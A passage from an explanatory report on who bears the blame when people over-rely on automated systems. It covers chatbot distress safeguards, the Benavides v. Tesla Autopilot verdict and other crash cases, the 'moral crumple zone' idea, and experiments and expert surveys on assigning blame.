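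A chatbot company may have months of messages from a user in distress, which is far more information than Ford had about a driver from a camera on the steering column. Reading those messages raises serious privacy concerns, but a company that already scans them for dangerous content can't say it had no way to notice the user's distress.

### Whether a general-purpose tool can guard against every use

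A developer that sells a tool for nearly everything can't build a safeguard for each thing people might do with it, and no sensible version of the case against designers requires that. The duty covers serious harms that the developer can foresee and prevent at reasonable cost. After two or three years of complaints and court decisions, it is easy to write a short list of such harms, which would include invented citations, dangerous medical advice and conversations about suicide. A developer would have a much better excuse for a harm that nobody had reported before.

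A more difficult objection is that safeguards can also do harm, because most people who mention suicide to a chatbot are not in immediate danger. Some are grieving or writing a novel. Suppose 1,500 of every million users are in danger, and a detector flags 90 percent of them along with 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people who are in danger and 9,985 who are not, or about seven false alarms for every true one. Ending every flagged conversation would cut off thousands of people who only wanted to talk, and it might leave someone in danger with nobody to talk to.

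Adding up evidence could help, as it would have with the San Antonio driver's glances. If a user had to trigger the detector in two separate conversations, and the results were independent, the detector would flag 1,215 people in danger and only about 100 others. Real results would be worse because they wouldn't be fully independent. A novelist, for example, may trigger the detector every day for the same innocent reason. A company can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. Showing a crisis line's number does little harm even when the alarm is false, but contacting a parent or the police needs much stronger grounds.

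The reply about general purposes is also weaker when the company chose to make its chatbot general-purpose. Air Canada could confine its chatbot to travel, and a developer can offer a version for teenagers that refuses some kinds of conversation. Each restriction takes something away from careful users, as a geofence does. An adult with an embarrassing medical question may value a chatbot that will discuss anything, which is a good reason to restrict teenagers' accounts more tightly than adults'. The company then has to find out who is a teenager, which is difficult without collecting more personal information from everyone.

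## How courts and the public have divided the blame

Most lawsuits against chatbot makers have not reached a jury, but juries have decided several cases about Autopilot, including *Benavides v. Tesla*. Prosecutors have also had to decide whom to charge after fatal crashes, and psychologists have asked members of the public whom they would blame.

### The crash in Key Largo

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S in the dark on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was talking on his phone, dropped it and bent down to look for it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car went through the junction at about 62 mph and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked off the road. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

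McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family before the trial. He accepted responsibility, and Tesla emphasized his admission that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. But he also testified that he had trusted the car to warn him and brake if something was in the way, which the plaintiffs could use against Tesla.

The plaintiffs didn't dispute that McGee was distracted, according to WSHB, a law firm that writes from the defence side. They argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, relied on a poor measure of attention and marketed the system in a way that encouraged drivers to trust it too much. Tesla replied that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that the plaintiffs' experts had only speculated that a different design would have changed what McGee did. It also pointed out that one of those experts drives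 a Model S and called it the best car he'd ever had, which proves little, since people can love a car and still think one of its features is dangerous.

Tesla's point about speculation is stronger. A geofence would have kept Autopilot off that road, but McGee might have reached for his phone anyway. At that speed, he would have traveled about 450 feet before a camera with Ford's five-second rule made a sound. To blame the missing safeguards, the jury had to believe he would have behaved differently in a car that offered less help or checked on him more often. His testimony about trusting the car supports this, though a driver who has killed someone has a reason to remember it that way.

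Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the manufacturing defect claim because nobody had shown that this car differed from Tesla's design. She also dismissed a negligent misrepresentation claim because Tesla had no direct duty to the plaintiffs that could support it. The claims about the design and the warnings remained, so the jury had to decide almost exactly this report's question, whether a maker can be at fault for a car built as it intended.

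Some of what the jury heard was less relevant to that question. Judge Bloom excluded most of the other Tesla crashes the plaintiffs wanted to mention but allowed a few similar ones. She had also criticised their lawyers for taking Elon Musk's statements out of context, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*. Tesla later complained that Musk's remarks, the other crashes and a false story about a cover-up of data from McGee's car had swayed the jury.

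Tesla's last complaint became weaker two months after the company made it. According to Electrek, the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations because an independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had said did not exist. Tesla still has a point about relevance, because how a company handles data after a crash may reflect on its honesty but can't have helped cause the crash.

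### From percentages to $243 million

After about seven hours, the jurors valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million. Under comparative fault, they assigned 67 percent of the blame to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla.

| | Total loss | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.47 million | $39.53 million |
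| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million | $46.90 million |
| Both | $129 million | $42.57 million | $86.43 million |

Under Florida law, each party generally pays only its own share of the damages. Tesla therefore doesn't owe McGee's $86.43 million, and the victims can collect from him only what he agreed to pay in the settlement. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing its total to $242.57 million.

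The size of the award against Tesla does not show that the jury mainly blamed the company. About 82 percent of the money was punitive damages, and the judge had told jurors to consider Tesla's financial resources when setting them. Hanson Bridgett puts Tesla's worth at roughly $1 trillion, so the punitive damages were about 0.02 percent of its value (the firm's own percentage is a hundred times too small). A poorer company that had done the same thing would probably have paid much less.

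Tesla could also have paid less. Fortune (2025) reported that the company turned down a $60 million settlement with the plaintiffs before the trial. Tesla thinks even the compensation was far too high, noting that Angulo's lawyers asked for $54 million and the jury gave him $70 million. It calculates that the total compensation should have been at most $69 million, and its own share about $23 million.

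How much a defendant owes for a given share of the fault also depends on who sues. Suppose McGee had been the one injured, with losses of $10 million, and a jury had divided the fault the same way. In a state such as California, which reduces a plaintiff's compensation by his own share of the fault, he would receive $3.3 million. Under a rule Florida adopted in 2023, he would receive nothing, because he was more than half at fault for his own injuries.

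The percentages are also much less precise than they look. Jurors have no formula for combining how badly each party behaved with how much each contributed to the harm. They don't have to explain their reasoning either, so we can't tell from the 33 percent whether they cared most about the missing geofence, the weak monitoring or the warnings. Another reasonable jury might have said 20 percent or 45, and each percentage point was worth $1.29 million in compensation.

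On February 20, 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal. To uphold a verdict, a judge need only find that a reasonable jury could have reached it on the evidence, not that she would have reached it herself. Tesla's appeal, No. 26-10858, is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). If the court overturns only the punitive damages, the jury's division of fault could survive.

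### The trials Tesla won

Tesla had won at least two earlier trials over Autopilot, both in California state courts. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a kerb with Autopilot on. Tesla said she had used the system on city streets although the manual warned against it. Jurors told reporters that Tesla had warned drivers clearly and that distraction was to blame.

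In October 2023 a jury in Riverside County cleared Tesla over the death of Micah Lee, whose Model 3 had left a motorway, hit a palm tree and caught fire. Two passengers were seriously injured. Tesla said that Lee had been drinking and that it wasn't clear Autopilot was on. The jury voted nine to three, the narrowest majority that can decide a civil case in California, although Marquette University Law School describes it as having "no trouble" clearing Tesla. The jury found only that the car had no manufacturing defect, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the design made overreliance too easy.

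Hsu's case is therefore the closer comparison with *Benavides*. Both drivers used Autopilot on roads that Tesla had warned them about, but the juries reached opposite conclusions about Tesla's liability. One difference is that Hsu sought damages for a crash in her own car, while Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who never received Tesla's warnings. The juries also heard different evidence about different crashes, so the later verdict is not a correction of the earlier one.

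### The cases that never reached a jury

Most cases against Tesla are dismissed or settled. In April 2024 the company settled with the family of the Mountain View driver just before trial. By July 2026 it had settled a suit over the death of Johna Story, 71, who had stopped on an Arizona highway to direct traffic around an earlier crash. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving hit her in blinding sun glare. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that her daughter had sued both Tesla and the driver.

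Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in February 2023 when his Tesla Model S hit a fire engine on a California motorway at about 70 mph. Autopilot had been on for about 12 minutes. According to the lawsuit, *Mendoza v. Tesla*, he believed the car "would drive itself". Tesla said he had ignored warnings in the manual and in the car. The company settled in September 2026, after a court had ruled in the case on the name "Autopilot".

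The judge, Vince Chhabria, called the name "plausibly misleading". He also let the family base their claim on Musk's statements, including one that a car with Autopilot was "probably better" than a human driver, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), adds that in the same May 2025 ruling he dismissed a claim that Tesla had concealed the truth but allowed the misrepresentation claim to proceed.

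Those two decisions are consistent, since a company can disclose everything in its manual and still mislead people elsewhere. The ruling also helps explain why misrepresentation could matter in *Mendoza* but not in *Benavides*, because a driver can say he trusted a car because of its name, and a woman standing beside a parked car can't.

At that stage, however, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' account of the facts is true and asks whether it would support a claim. Judge Chhabria didn't decide whether the name had misled Mendoza Martinez, and because of the settlement, no jury will. The settlement isn't evidence that it did, either. Tesla may have expected to lose, or wanted to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial in which Musk's words would have been central.

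Settlements also make Tesla's record in court hard to interpret. If a company faces 20 lawsuits, settles the 15 it expects to lose and wins four of the other five at trial, it can truthfully say that it won 80 percent of its trials. With only a few Autopilot trials so far, the verdicts are very weak evidence of how often Tesla is at fault.

### Two drivers in criminal court

In criminal court, two well-known cases went entirely one way. Prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel and not the company.

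In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator Uber paid to supervise the car, had been streaming a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road, and that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been watching. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks badly, failing to supervise its operators and doing too little about their complacency. Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and its engineers had disabled the car's automatic emergency braking.

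In 2019 a county prosecutor said there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the next year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

The other case began in December 2019 in Gardena, California. Kevin Aziz Riad's Model S, with Autopilot on, came off a motorway, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing both people in it. The car's data showed that he had a hand on the wheel but hadn't braked in the six minutes before the crash. He pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter and received two years' probation. The victims' families also sued Tesla, but nobody charged the company.

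The companies may still have done something wrong. A prosecutor has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and it is far easier to show that one driver ignored a red light than that anyone at a large company was criminally reckless in designing a monitoring system. American prosecutors rarely charge companies with killing people.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people tend to wrongly blame an automated system's failure on a human who had only limited control over it. She compares the human operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. Her main examples are the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed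 into the Atlantic in 2009.

The Tempe crash is often treated as a textbook case, and it partly fits. A low-ranking employee got a criminal record for a crash that managers and engineers had made more likely. She had no say in whether the emergency brake was on or whether a second person sat beside her. People are also bad at supervising a car that usually drives itself without help.

But the NTSB thought Vasquez could probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe just by looking up, and nothing about the car made her stream a television show. Although she had little control over how dangerous her job was, she had a good deal over how she did it. It seems fairer to say that Uber got too little of the blame than that Vasquez deserved none.

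The Gardena case fits less well, because Riad had a visible red light in front of him and a brake under his foot. Tesla shares the fault if it let a system built for motorways keep driving at 74 mph towards a city junction, but that doesn't make Riad a scapegoat. Both drivers' sentences were also fairly light for crimes that involved a death.

*Benavides* counts against a strong version of Elish's idea. McGee behaved at least as badly as Riad, yet the jury blamed the company too. The type of court may be part of the reason. In a civil case, the victims have good reason to seek a defendant with money, and their lawyers can demand a company's internal records. A criminal case starts with a suspect, who is likely to be the driver because that is who the police find at the scene.

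Her idea of a "moral crumple zone" would fit best if prosecutors charged a driver who had no chance of preventing the crash and left the maker alone. Watching the road wasn't enough in the simulator study, where all 32 drivers crossed into the oncoming lane when the car failed in a bend. It also wasn't enough for some of the Tesla drivers who had switched off the steering by accident and didn't know it.

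### What people say in experiments

Experiments can isolate factors that occur together in real crashes. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues described hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A human and a machine shared control of the car, with one driving and the other able to step in. When only one of them made a mistake, people mostly blamed that one. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human.

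Blaming the machine less because the human also erred is a poor way to judge fault, since the human's mistake doesn't make the machine's any smaller. In cases of overreliance, both the system and the person nearly always miss something. Awad and colleagues therefore worried that juries would be too easy on the makers of shared-control cars, and suggested that national safety rules might work better. The *Benavides* jury did put more of the fault on the human, as their result would predict, but McGee's driving was bad enough to explain that by itself.

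The 2022 paper on drivers blamed for crashes they cannot reasonably avoid is more worrying. Its participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to prevent the crash, but they still blamed mainly the driver. If people's judgements about blame depend little on what the driver was able to do, those judgements are weak evidence of what he deserved. The finding is also the best experimental support for Elish, since participants blamed someone they knew had less control.

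Later studies don't all agree. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers in difficult situations, even those that were harder for the machine. Liu and Du (2022) found that when a human and an automated system were equally responsible for a crash, people tended to blame the system and its creators more. The studies used different stories and questions, which may explain some of the disagreement. The disagreement at least shows that small changes in how a crash is described can change who gets the blame.

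*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 157 people planned a course schedule with a simulated academic adviser. In some versions, the adviser missed an invalid course. Then one of three things happened: an AI assistant caught the mistake automatically, the assistant caught it because the adviser had asked it to check, or the adviser corrected it without AI. All participants ended up with a valid schedule.

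People trusted the adviser less after a mistake, but they didn't trust the AI significantly more for catching it. The way the AI was involved made no significant difference either. But each of the six versions of the experiment had only about 26 people, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect.

This resembles a crumple zone in that customers lost trust in the human who dealt with them. But the adviser made the mistakes, so it was reasonable to trust the adviser less. The experiment also measured trust, not blame. A better test of overreliance would have the AI make the mistake and the adviser pass it on. People would then have to decide how much to blame an adviser for believing a machine that is usually right.

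### Whom experts would make responsible

Experts on AI risk tend to disagree with the people who blamed the driver. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which people rate anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their ratings. The experts rated only risks they knew about, and 111 of them claimed expertise in "overreliance and unsafe use".

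They scored each group's responsibility for dealing with a risk from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). For nearly all of the 24 risks, developers of general-purpose AI got a median score of 4 or 5. Governments, regulators and standards bodies usually did too. People affected by AI mostly got 2 or 3, although they were among the most exposed to harm. Users also scored low on most risks, though Saeri and colleagues describe their responsibility as moderate to high on many others.

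One expert commenting on overreliance wanted to hold the companies that deploy AI responsible as well. The expert wrote that these companies can ignore good safeguards a developer has provided, and often have reasons to. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool and gives its doctors two minutes per patient makes overreliance much more likely, whatever the developer did.

The experts ranked overreliance 20th of 24 risks for severity, but it came eighth when each of them named the three risks that worried them most.

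The survey has two weaknesses as evidence about fault. Only nine of the experts said they worked for a leading AI company and 12 for a government, the groups they held most responsible. More importantly, they were asked who should deal with a risk, and their scores combined who ought to act, who is able to and who helps cause the harm. A developer can score 5 because only it can fix the problem, even if it has done nothing wrong.

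The experts and the public may therefore disagree less than they seem to. Someone could give McGee most of the blame for the Key Largo crash and still think Tesla was in the best position to stop the next driver from doing the same.

No survey can show how much of the blame either of them deserves. Saeri and colleagues say of their own results that better evidence could settle many of the disagreements about who is exposed to a risk, but that disagreements about responsibility are "largely normative". After two weeks of testimony, jurors can know a great deal about what McGee did and what Tesla knew, but they still have to decide how much care a carmaker owes to people standing beside the road.
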